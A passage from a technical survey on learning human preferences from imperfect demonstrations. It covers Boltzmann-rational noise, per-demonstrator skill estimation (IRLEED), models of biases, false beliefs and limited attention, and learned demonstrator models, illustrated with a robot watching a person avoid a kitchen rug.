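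That paper also suggests a better use for a low β, as a sign that the robot's features may not explain what the person is doing. A robot that learned from every correction, whatever the value of β, picked up preferences that nobody had meant to teach it. In the kitchen, a robot that used β this way would at least detect that its features might not explain the detour.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β, so a low value can mean the person wasn't attending to that feature. The robot then asks for another demonstration focused on the neglected features and assumes a high β for them when learning from it. This could help a robot that has a feature for the rug but has seen only careless trips, though it doesn't help if the rug is missing from the robot's features.

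### A separate β for each person

With several demonstrators, the observer can assume that they share a reward function and give each one a separate β. Suppose a second person takes the long route 19 times in 20. The logarithm of 19 is 2.94, about twice the first person's 1.39, so if both people dislike the rug equally, the second is about twice as consistent. The second person might instead dislike the rug more, but assuming a shared reward function rules that out.

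Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, dropped this assumption and inferred each person's skill and preferences together. They define expertise as the ability to choose the actions that best serve one's own objective, so someone with unusual goals can still be an expert. Their method starts with a list of possible reward weights θ and skill levels, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each pair:

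$$P(\theta,\beta\mid\text{demonstrations})\propto P(\text{demonstrations}\mid\theta,\beta)\,P(\theta,\beta)$$

They write the formula with a temperature, 1/β, so a high number in their results means low skill. A second version of the method searches a continuous range of values instead of a list. It was more accurate when the true values were missing from the list, but took about four times as long.

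In simulation, a robot crossed areas with rules such as preferred roads and restricted zones. Assuming the wrong skill level for the demonstrator led to roughly 100 times as much regret as inferring skill and preferences together. This comparison somewhat favours joint inference, because the researchers deliberately chose a wrong level far from the truth and always included the true combination of skill and preferences among the candidates. When they left it out, regret from joint inference rose about sixfold.

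The team then applied the method to six people who had each drawn up traffic rules for a simulated warehouse and steered a robot through it once. The estimated temperatures were about 0.3 for three of them (a β of roughly 3.3) and between 0.87 and 1 for the other three (a β of roughly 1), who were therefore judged less skilled. Two of these less skilled users took the longest routes and often drove against the road directions they had set.

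The third, user 07, took 132 steps and never entered a restricted zone, which was about as good as the skilled group's runs. But the method gave a temperature of 0.87, because two explanations fitted the run. Either user 07 was skilled and didn't care about the preferred roads, or user 07 was unskilled and didn't care about the restricted zones. Averaging over both produced a mediocre skill level that neither explanation supports. Joint inference had narrowed the question of noise or style to these two explanations, but one run wasn't enough to choose between them.

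The results for user 06 are also a reason for caution. The method inferred that this person gave no weight to the roads, and the best route under those preferences went against the road directions 37 times, compared with 23 in the person's own run. But user 06 had drawn the roads, which suggests that at least some of their violations were slips. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a complete list of features, and that a missing one can make a person look less skilled than they are.

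### Skill that varies from place to place

People can be careful in one part of a task and clumsy in another. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, therefore replaced the single β with a function β(s) of the state. When $R(s)$ is the reward in each state, the probability of a trajectory ζ is

$$P(\zeta)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{s\in\zeta}\beta(s)\,R(s)\Big)$$

Only the product of β(s) and $R(s)$ affects the prediction, which creates a new ambiguity between skill and reward. Suppose the rug takes up one of the 4 steps on the short route, every step has a reward of −1, and β is 1 everywhere except on the rug. The model matches the ten trips if β is 5.39 on the rug, which would mean that the person doesn't dislike the rug and is just unusually precise when standing on it. The 5.39 is the step's ordinary penalty of 1 plus the 4.39 from before, now labelled as skill.

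Lerner acknowledges that with one demonstrator, nothing distinguishes the reward parameters from the skill parameters. He proposes using several demonstrators who share a reward function but each have their own β(s). He planned to test this on data from 88 players of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. He completed only a small check with simulated agents that followed his model exactly, so it is unknown whether the approach works on people.

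### IRLEED: estimating bias and precision together

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow people to differ in what they pursue as well as in how consistently they pursue it. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator $i$ the reward weights $\theta+\varepsilon_i$. The shared part θ is the true reward, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the person's bias, or deviation from it. The person's policy is

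$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta_i\,Q_{\theta+\varepsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the value of an action under the person's own weights, including a bonus for keeping later choices random. Beliaev and Pedarsani say a demonstrator has high accuracy when the bias is small and high precision when $\beta_i$ is large. A demonstrator can be precise but inaccurate, reliably pursuing a slightly wrong goal.

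They fit all three quantities by making the demonstrations as probable as possible. As in maximum entropy IRL, the algorithm compares the demonstrator's average feature counts $\tilde f_i$ with the counts $\bar f_i$ that the current model predicts. If $L$ is the logarithm of the demonstrations' probability, its slopes are

$$\nabla_{\theta}L=\sum_i\beta_i(\tilde f_i-\bar f_i),\qquad \nabla_{\varepsilon_i}L=\beta_i(\tilde f_i-\bar f_i),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_i}=(\theta+\varepsilon_i)^{\top}(\tilde f_i-\bar f_i)$$

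The algorithm computes each person's predicted policy, adjusts θ, $\varepsilon_i$ and $\beta_i$ along these slopes, and repeats. Everyone's mismatches affect the shared weights θ, but those of precise people count for more. Each person's bias is affected only by their own mismatches. The precision $\beta_i$ falls when the predicted behaviour would earn more reward than the person's actual behaviour, under the reward function estimated for that person. With every bias at 0 and every $\beta_i$ at 1, the method becomes ordinary maximum entropy IRL, which treats all the demonstrations as the work of one expert. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the ordinary method performs only as well as the average demonstrator.

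These equations don't determine which part of the reward is shared. Adding any vector to θ and subtracting it from every $\varepsilon_i$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani accept that the true reward is only one of several best fits and offer no guarantee of finding it. In the neural-network version of IRLEED, they penalise large squared deviations, which assumes that everyone differs only slightly from a common reward.

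This assumption matters a great deal for an unusual person. In a household of five, suppose four people don't mind the rug and the fifth has $w=4.39$. If the model fits everyone exactly with each $\beta_i$ at 1, the squared deviations are smallest when the shared weight is the average, $4.39/5\approx0.88$. Avoiding the rug takes 3 extra steps, so a robot that follows the shared reward will walk across it. The model still includes the fifth person's preference, since their own total is 4.39, but IRLEED classes 3.51 of that as bias. The model would be the same whether the 3.51 was a bias or a style that the person would stand by.

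### IRLEED's results

Beliaev and Pedarsani first tested IRLEED in a gridworld with five simulated demonstrators, across 121 combinations of accuracy and precision. Its policies earned 30.3 per cent more reward on average than those of maximum entropy IRL. The advantage was greatest when demonstrators were precise but inaccurate, the case that β alone can't handle. In one example, the demonstrators visited a corner too often. Ordinary IRL inferred a high reward there, while IRLEED removed most of the distortion. The simulation suited the method because the researchers drew each demonstrator's bias at random around zero, so the biases tended to cancel out, which a bias shared by all the demonstrators would not do.

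They then tested IRLEED on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. They mainly compared it with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), a modern IRL method that IRLEED builds on. With imprecise and inaccurate demonstrators, IRLEED achieved 1.55 times the best demonstrator's score on the pole task and 1.28 times on the lander task, against 0.97 and 0.68 for IQ. With clean demonstrations, the two methods performed nearly equally. Beliaev and Pedarsani also compared IRLEED with ILEED, an earlier method that copies actions and assumes that every demonstrator knows the true reward. In six tests with flawed demonstrations, IRLEED did better in four and tied in two of the pole tests.

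For human data, Beliaev and Pedarsani turned to two Atari games. They combined runs by a trained program with recordings of skilled human players, and measured the average score of the resulting policies:

| Training data | Space Invaders, IQ | Space Invaders, IRLEED | Qbert, IQ | Qbert, IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 754 | 768 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Humans only | 179 | 123 | 809 | 1,087 |
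| Both | 755 | 910 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

IRLEED's average advantage on the combined data was 17 per cent. This is weak evidence that it can deal with human error, because the human players were better than the program. They averaged 1,801 points in Space Invaders to the program's 1,285, and 17,340 in Qbert to its 14,760. The human data were hard to learn from because they came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and timing. The experiment shows that IRLEED can use a badly matched source, but it doesn't test whether the method can identify a person's mistakes.

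In a final test, a simulated one-legged robot learned hopping from one expert run and two worse ones. IRLEED again did better than IQ, although both would have done better with the expert run alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the recovered reward only in the gridworld, and elsewhere measured only how well the policies performed.

### Imitation without a reward function

A newer method drops the attempt to find out what people value. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that each demonstrator's record mixes behaviour from one optimal policy with behaviour from one worse policy. For demonstrator $i$, a share $\alpha_i$ of the state-action pairs comes from the optimal policy:

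$$\rho_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,\rho^{*}(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\text{sub}}(s,a)$$

Here ρ is how often each state-action pair occurs. The algorithm trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each pair, without labels for which pairs are good or how skilled each demonstrator is. If Ana acts well 90 per cent of the time and Ben 10 per cent, actions typical of Ana are probably good. The algorithm starts with random guesses for each demonstrator's share of good actions, uses them to score every action, recalculates the shares from the scores and repeats. It then trains a policy by reinforcement learning, using the scores as the reward, and keeps refining the scores as the policy improves.

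The scores can come out reversed, with Ben rated as the expert, and still fit the data equally well. This is a practical case of the sign problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Pan and colleagues solve it by asking an expert to label a few actions, and found that one label worked about as well as five. For an unusual person, the outcome may depend on who that expert is. If the two policies are the two routes past the rug, labels from a housemate who thinks the detour is silly will make the method treat the long route as the mistake.

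Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with six demonstrators. When the demonstrators' shares of optimal actions ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, the method estimated them almost exactly, and a four-legged robot scored 6,085, compared with 1,744 for the best competing method without labels. When the shares were all between 5 and 15 per cent, the first estimates were too high, at 18 to 29 per cent in one walking task, but later refinement corrected most of the wrongly labelled actions. The comparison included ILEED but not IRLEED.

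These results are strong for imitation, but the method outputs a policy. The score measures how closely an action resembles what better demonstrators do in the same situation, not why they do it. If the rug moves, a robot has no basis for judging whether the old detour still makes sense. All the simulated demonstrators also shared the same two policies, so the tests included no one who did the task well in a different way.

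### What the noise contained in 40 demonstrations

Real people don't fall into such clear groups. For *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a robot arm in a university lobby and recruited 40 passers-by who were unfamiliar with robots. Each person used a game controller to make the arm pick up a jar of toppings and pour some onto an ice cream. They had up to three minutes to practise and then one attempt.

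Of the 40 attempts, 34 succeeded. The arm's paths varied widely. Some of the variation came from clumsy steering, but much of it had a purpose. Fourteen people shook the jar slightly after picking it up, to test whether the gripper had a firm hold. Seventeen poured out a few toppings first to check that the jar was above the ice cream. One person returned the arm to its starting position after a bad grip, began again and succeeded.

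For someone who can't tell how firm the grip is, a shake is a sensible way to find out. A model that includes only the positions of the arm and the jar would treat the shake as wasted movement and lower the person's β. Yu and colleagues conclude that human demonstrations are "noisy" in a meaningful way, and that partly trained programs or good runs with added noise are poor substitutes for them. That criticism applies to IRLEED's hopping test and to all the demonstrators that Pan and colleagues used.

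Each person made only one attempt, so the study can't show who would shake the jar every time and who would stop after learning to trust the gripper. It does show that a low β can result from different strategies and deliberate checks as well as from slips.

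## Modelling biases, false beliefs and limited attention

A model with a single β treats every departure from the best choice as the same kind of error, so it can't describe a person who repeatedly makes one particular mistake. An observer who suspects what that mistake is can add it to the demonstrator model with an adjustable strength, and infer that strength together with the reward function. The robot in the kitchen could then consider that the person may dislike walking on the rug, may think it is wet, or may plan only one step ahead.

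### Errors as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, express many errors as changes to the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state for a perfect planner:

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

For each action $a$, the planner adds the immediate reward $r$ to the discounted value of the next state $s'$, and averages over the states that might come next. The value of $s$ is the highest of these averages. Since $V$ appears on both sides, a computer starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. People can get each part of this calculation wrong:

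| Error | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Random slips (Boltzmann rationality) | Replace the maximum with an average that gives better actions more weight, depending on β |
| Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power $n$ and rescale; above 1, likely outcomes look more certain than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by $e^{\omega(r+\gamma V(s'))}$ and rescale; a positive ω makes good outcomes look likelier |
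| Loss aversion | Replace gains with $\log(1+r)$ and losses with $-c\log(1+\lvert r\rvert)$ |
| Judging an experience by its best moment | Replace $r+\gamma V(s')$ with the larger of $r$ and $(1-\alpha)r+\alpha V(s')$ |
| Short-sightedness | Use a smaller γ, or apply the equation only $h$ times |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Replace $r+\gamma V(s')$ with $(r+V(s'))/(1+kV(s'))$ |

The observer works out how a person would act under each possible combination of reward function and strength of error, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain the recorded actions.

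### Giving in to temptation, or walking around it

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for hyperbolic discounters, who divide a reward $d$ steps away by $1+kd$. In their example, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. She can reach a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop, and the route to the café passes the branch further from her starting point.

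As a made-up example, suppose a donut is worth 7 on arrival and −4 one step later, while the café's meal is worth 0 on arrival and 8 one step later. The donut shops are 5 and 6 steps away, the café is 8, and $k$ is 1. At the start, the café is worth $8/10=0.80$ to Alice and the nearer donut shop is worth $7/6-4/7\approx0.60$, so she sets off for the café. When she is one step from the second donut shop, the café is worth $8/5=1.60$ and the donut $7/2-4/3\approx2.17$, so she eats a donut, even though without discounting the meal is worth 8 and the donut only 3.

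Evans and colleagues call Alice a naive planner because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth is equally impatient, but she is a sophisticated planner. She knows what would happen on Alice's route, so she takes a longer path that avoids the second donut shop. If the path adds 2 steps, the café is worth $8/12\approx0.67$ to her at the start, which is still more than the nearer donut shop is worth.

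The two planners share one formula for the expected value of an action:

$$EU_{s,d}[a]=\frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

$U$ is the undiscounted reward, and $a'$ is the action the planner expects to take next. The naive planner predicts $a'$ using the delay $d+1$, as if she will weigh her options later the same way she does now. The sophisticated planner predicts it using a delay of 0, because that is the delay she will apply when she chooses $a'$. Both choose with Boltzmann noise.

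Evans and colleagues jointly infer the rewards, the person's beliefs about which places are open, the type of planner, $k$ and the amount of noise. They conclude from Alice's path that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, because she set off for it, but the preference must be weak enough for a donut to tempt her. Beth's path has more possible explanations. For example, if a noodle shop along her route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, then settled for the café.

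Beth's detour resembles the detour around the rug. She takes it deliberately and would defend it if asked, even though she doesn't enjoy long walks. A robot that guided her along the shorter path to save her two steps would lead her to the donuts she is trying to avoid.

To test whether people reason in the same way, Evans and colleagues showed 50 participants three trips by one person, who ended up at a donut shop twice and reached the café once, by Beth's route. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants also thought so. Without the bias, the model inferred a preference for donuts. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 54 per cent has a margin of error of 7 points, making it consistent with an even split, and the 59 per cent depends on the probability the researchers assigned to heavy noise.

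People's explanations also depended on what they knew about the diner. In one experiment, 120 participants who knew that the diner was well informed and had been to the café before rated temptation as the best explanation. In another, 71 participants without this information wrote their own explanations, and they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model's top three explanations were the same as those of the second group. Its inferences therefore roughly match those of ordinary observers, but the diners were invented, so nobody could check whether the observers were right.

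### Acting well in a world that isn't there

Someone who wrongly believes the kitchen rug is wet may still plan perfectly given that belief. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, try to recover such beliefs by inferring the transition function $T$ that a person has in mind. Recording what happened after each action isn't enough, because this $T$ describes what the person expected to happen.

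They therefore start with tasks whose reward functions $R_i$ they know. For each task $i$, the person's action values have to satisfy a version of the Bellman equation that uses the believed transitions in place of the real ones:

$$Q_i(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big],\qquad V_i(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_i(s,a)}$$

The algorithm adjusts $T$ and all the $Q_i$ together to make the person's actions probable under the Boltzmann rule, with a penalty wherever the two sides of the equation differ. The rewards are fixed and the actions are recorded, so only the belief remains to be inferred.

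One task isn't enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. If they only ever steer towards one target, the belief that every action leads straight there would explain everything they do. Several targets rule this out, since the same belief has to account for all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs, so that a person could be wrong about which button does what but couldn't believe in effects that no button has. This helped when the confusion was the same everywhere, but less reliably when it varied from place to place.

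In a simulated grid, Reddy and colleagues scrambled a user's controls so that, for example, the "left" button moved the user down. Ordinary IRL failed to learn the user's reward function. When they first inferred the user's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, IRL learned accurate rewards on new tasks. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach. Reddy and colleagues connect the result to the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Known rewards limit this ambiguity, but they are hard to obtain outside a laboratory. The kitchen robot could ask the person to fetch a spoon as fast as possible, but someone who dislikes the rug might still walk around it.

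Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. The players' actions made most sense if the game ran more slowly than it did, as though they underestimated gravity. The assistant inferred what a player expected each action to do, then carried out the action whose real effect came closest. With help, players landed more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

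The help clearly worked, but that doesn't prove the players held the inferred belief. The assisted spacecraft flew 30 per cent more slowly on average, which would also help someone who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. They found the same model for each player as for the earlier players combined, so the study offers no evidence that the method can detect one person's unusual belief. They also assume that beliefs stay fixed, which isn't true of someone who is still learning.

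### Plans that stop halfway

Many mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who plans a little, acts, and then plans again. Each time they plan, a randomly drawn limit sets how many future situations they can examine. Their search is partly random but favours situations that look close to the goal. They then follow the resulting partial plan exactly until it ends or something unexpected happens.

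The randomness is therefore in the planning rather than in the individual steps, so an observer interprets a wrong turn differently. In one of the test mazes, each key opens one door and the player wants one of three gems. A player sets off towards the blue gem, realises that a second door is in the way, and goes back for another key. Under the Boltzmann rule, undoing a step is a fairly likely accident, so an observer who uses it still favours the yellow gem after the player has turned back. An observer who expects partial plans recognises the return as a new plan and switches to blue. The same observer can identify the goal of a player who wastes their only key and gets stuck.

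To run this inference, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keep a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. They extend a guess only when the player goes beyond its plan, drop guesses that stop fitting, and occasionally try replacements. The results had a correlation of 0.89 with the judgements of eight people who watched ten games. Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann noise reached 0.51, even though they gave it advance access to the players' paths to help its calculations.

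The gap in accuracy is smaller. Three quarters of the way through a game, the planning model ranked the right gem first in 74 per cent of the maze problems, and the Boltzmann version with advance access did so in 80 per cent. Without advance access, the Boltzmann version scored 33 per cent, no better than chance, because its calculation had not converged, so that result is little evidence of how people plan. The planning model also did fairly well with five real players, whose search habits the researchers didn't know. It was right 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in a word-building game with five possible goals. In both games, though, the observer had a short list of goals that included the right one.

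*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents intent as a small computer program instead of using the short list. The program sets out goals, their order and any constraints, such as keeping a mug upright. A vision-language model proposes programs after seeing one to three demonstrations, and a robot planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would be if the person had that intent.

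The score uses two Boltzmann rules, one for choosing a strategy and one for carrying it out. If $C$ is the cost of one way of carrying out a strategy, then

$$P(\text{strategy})\propto e^{-\beta_{\text{plan}}F},\qquad F=-\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{traj}}}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta_{\text{traj}}C}\,\mathbf{1}\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for attempts that work and 0 for those that fail, and the average covers the attempts that the planner would make. Suppose the short route has a cost of 1 but half of all attempts fail, while the long route has a cost of 1.5 and always works. With both βs at 1, $F$ is $1+\ln2\approx1.69$ for the short route and 1.5 for the long one, so the model expects people to prefer the long route. Having two βs also means that somebody can choose a route very consistently and still walk it unsteadily. A single β would have to average the two.

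The planner also searches for strategies the person could have used but didn't. A detour counts as evidence of an intention only if a more direct plan was available and would otherwise have been better. This could prevent a serious misreading of the person with the walking frame, provided the planner's model includes what the frame can't do.

In 25 simulated sorting tasks, programs inferred from three demonstrations succeeded in 59 per cent of new scenes, compared with 22 per cent when the vision-language model worked without the planner's scores. On a real robot arm, Zandonati and colleagues recovered the intent in three of four longer tasks. After three demonstrations, the resulting plans succeeded in 57 per cent of new scenes, compared with 10 per cent without the scores. These are good results for learning a goal from very little data. But the designers decide which inefficiencies the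 cost $C$ allows for, and the team didn't test the method on demonstrators with a known bias or a false belief.

### Things the person didn't notice

A person can also plan well with an incomplete picture. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who pays attention to a set of objects $C$ and then acts as if nothing else existed. The driver chooses the set with probability

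$$P(C\mid s)\propto\exp\big(V(s,\pi_C)-|C|+H_\lambda(s,C)\big)$$

$V(s,\pi_C)$ is how well the resulting driving would actually turn out, and $|C|$ is the number of objects in the set, which is included because each object takes effort to keep in mind. $H_\lambda$ represents habit by adding a weight λ for every object of a given type in the set, so a driver from a warm region might have a negative λ for ice. To find the weights, the algorithm sums the probability of the observed driving over all the sets the driver could have had in mind.

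The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers in a simple grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They recovered the drivers' habits of attention to ice and cones well, but those for parked cars were harder to recover. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers pay attention to parked cars whatever their habits are, so the habit hardly shows in their driving.

Banerjee and colleagues also asked whether ordinary IRL could explain inattention as a preference. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, and fitted an IRL model that could add a bonus for driving on it. The best-fitting model was noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes missed the destination. It also favoured one of two ice patches that the simulated driver crossed about equally often. So inattention can leave a pattern that a preference for ice doesn't reproduce. But they picked this scene to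 make the point, and their IRL model had only a few adjustable parameters.

For a more realistic test, they took ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of traffic recordings. The surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, while a trained program drove one car and could see only one other vehicle at a time. Which vehicle it saw depended on three habits related to other cars' relative direction and movement. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different habits and reliably recovered the weights from 80 short drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving.

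None of these drivers was human. The algorithm knew their reward function and predicted their driving with the same program that had produced it. The result shows that the calculation is feasible in real traffic scenes. It is still unknown whether human drivers have habits of this form, and Banerjee and colleagues call tests on people an important next step.

When the reward is unknown too, inattention is easy to confuse with indifference. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature its own β, but only the product of that β and the feature's reward weight affects behaviour, so a product of zero fits either explanation. The robot therefore asks about features that vary a lot between demonstrations. In a study with 12 people guiding a robot arm, naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward function slightly, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without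 naming it made the result worse by 0.018. The experimenters had told everyone to care about all the features, so the study couldn't test whether asking can distinguish inattention from indifference.

### Why a flawed person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that an observer can often learn more from someone who plans imperfectly than from a perfect planner, if the observer knows exactly which error the person makes.

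They measure what behaviour reveals by mutual information, the amount by which seeing the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the reward:

$$I(\theta;\pi)=H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid\pi)$$

$H(\theta)$ is the observer's uncertainty about the reward parameter θ before learning the person's policy π, and $H(\theta\mid\pi)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The proof uses a single choice between an action worth θ and an action worth nothing. In the kitchen example, suppose the long route is better than the short one by the equivalent of 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps, and the robot considers all four values equally likely. Its uncertainty is then 2 bits, which means two yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the value.

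A perfect planner always takes the long route for all four values of θ, so the robot learns nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73, 88, 95 or 98 per cent of the time, depending on θ. Each frequency corresponds to only one value, so a robot that knows the frequency can identify θ and gain all 2 bits of information. Chan and colleagues prove that the same result holds for any number of values.

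However, the robot has to know the exact frequencies, and a single trip yields only about 0.07 bits in this example. It must also know β, since a frequency alone can't separate β from the difference in value. The errors are informative because the observer knows how the person errs.

Systematic errors can help in the same way, by making behaviour depend on parts of the reward that wouldn't affect a perfect planner's choices. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a perfect planner goes around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so their path shows whether it has any value.

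The team checked how common this is in 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward functions each. For every error in the table except loss aversion, they found at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfect planner. Optimism helped most. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the finding doesn't mean that errors help in general.

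Chan and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated driver merging into traffic, who had one of four attitudes to speed. When the driver planned 7 steps ahead, all four attitudes produced much the same manoeuvre, and the observer gained less than 0.01 of the available 2 bits. When the driver planned only 3 steps ahead, the observer gained 1 bit, because a driver who cared a great deal about speed now overtook by leaving the road. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they teach robots.

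### When it is better not to infer anything

The same study finds problems with keeping the standard noisy model. Suppose a person dislikes the rug as much as 6 extra steps, but looks only one step ahead and always steps straight towards the table, so they end up on the rug every time. The robot assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and considers it equally likely that the person doesn't mind crossing the rug or that they dislike it as much as 6 extra steps.

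The short route is better by 3 if there is no cost and worse by 3 if the cost is 6, so each trip across the rug multiplies the odds in favour of "no cost" by $e^3\approx20$. The robot gives the truth a probability of under 5 per cent after one trip and about one in ten trillion after ten. A robot that had never watched the person would still be at 50 per cent. So would a robot with the right model, because this person crosses the rug either way.

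Chan and colleagues observed this effect in their random environments and in the driving task. They scored each observer by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. An observer that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational could score worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. The harm from using the wrong model was also much greater than the differences between biases under the right model. General theorems on misspecification address how large this harm can be.

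An observer that modelled the right type of error, even with the wrong strength, often did better than one that made the Boltzmann assumption. Confusing a small γ with a limited number of planning steps, both forms of short-sightedness, also did less harm than assuming noise. But the observer still needs a precise model to learn more than a perfect planner would reveal. These results all come from simulation because nobody has an independent record of a real person's reward function to compare the answer with, a problem that affects the whole subject.

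### Errors that imitate each other

An observer has to decide in advance which errors to consider, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone can't determine which ones. A longer list of errors is more likely to include what the person is really doing, but it also allows more explanations of the same behaviour.

At β = 1, the robot put the ten trips down to a dislike of the rug worth $w=4.39$ steps. Now let it also consider that the person may wrongly expect to slip with probability $p$ and spill the tea, which would be as bad as 10 steps. Any combination with

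$$w+10p=4.39$$

fits the trips equally well. The person may dislike the rug and expect no accident, or have nothing against it and expect to slip 44 per cent of the time. Between these extremes, the robot's answer depends entirely on what it assumed beforehand. Alice's trip to the second donut shop is ambiguous in the same way. Some of the participants in Evans and colleagues' study thought that she gave in to temptation, while others thought she preferred that branch or didn't know the nearer one was open.

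Steinhardt and Evans attribute the difficulty to machine learning in general, which is good at predicting what it can observe but worse at inferring hidden quantities. A model with five adjustable errors may predict a person's next trip very well and still be wrong about why they make it.

Watching the person in a situation where the explanations predict different behaviour would help. If the cup is empty, someone who only feared spilling the tea should take the short route, while someone who dislikes walking on the rug should still go around it. This test works only for explanations that the robot has thought of, which is a particular problem when the person is unusual. Suppose the person takes the long route because it passes a window they like to look out of. A robot that considers false beliefs but has no feature for the window may decide that the person is mistaken about the rug, and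 so treat a harmless preference as a bias. Because a handwritten list of errors may be incomplete, some researchers have tried to learn the demonstrator model from data instead.

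## Learning how people err from data

To learn the demonstrator model from data, a robot needs examples of people acting on known rewards, but it doesn't need a list of possible mistakes. It can learn how a reward function produces behaviour, then search for the reward function that best explains what a new person does. It can also learn to infer the reward directly from behaviour. Both methods still rely on assumptions about people, but these come from the examples instead of being built into the model.

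### A neural network in place of the demonstrator

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Boltzmann rationality can't distinguish these explanations, but an observer can if they know that people usually underestimate how long tasks take. Shah and colleagues asked whether a machine could learn such facts for itself.

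A neural network $f_\theta$ with adjustable weights θ represents the person. It takes an environment $w$ and a reward function $r$, and returns the probability of each action in each state. It is a value iteration network, whose layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. Training determines details such as where the person expects each action to lead.

A computer can calculate how a small change in the weights or in the reward function would change the predicted behaviour. The same network therefore serves for two searches:

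$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(w_i,r_i),\pi_i\big),\qquad \hat r=\arg\min_{r}L\big(f_{\hat\theta}(w,r),\pi\big)$$

$L$ measures the mismatch between the predicted and observed policies. The search on the left uses known rewards to learn how the person plans. The one on the right keeps the learned planner fixed and infers an unknown reward.

When all the rewards are unknown, Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out learning both the planner and the rewards from behaviour alone. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and each of their two algorithms adds a further assumption. Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer knows the rewards for some tasks. It learns the planner from 7,000 of these and infers the rewards in 1,000 others. Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network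 on 7,000 simulated examples of optimal behaviour and uses it to guess the rewards behind 8,000 observed policies. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

### What the learned planner recovered

The demonstrators were simulated agents in random 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal and five were biased: a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two agents that overestimated or underestimated the chance of the likeliest outcome. Six more were copies of these with Boltzmann noise. To score an inferred reward function, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for it and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward the plan earned, in per cent:

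| Method | Average over all 12 | Optimal agent | Boltzmann agent | Naive discounter with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Algorithm 1 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
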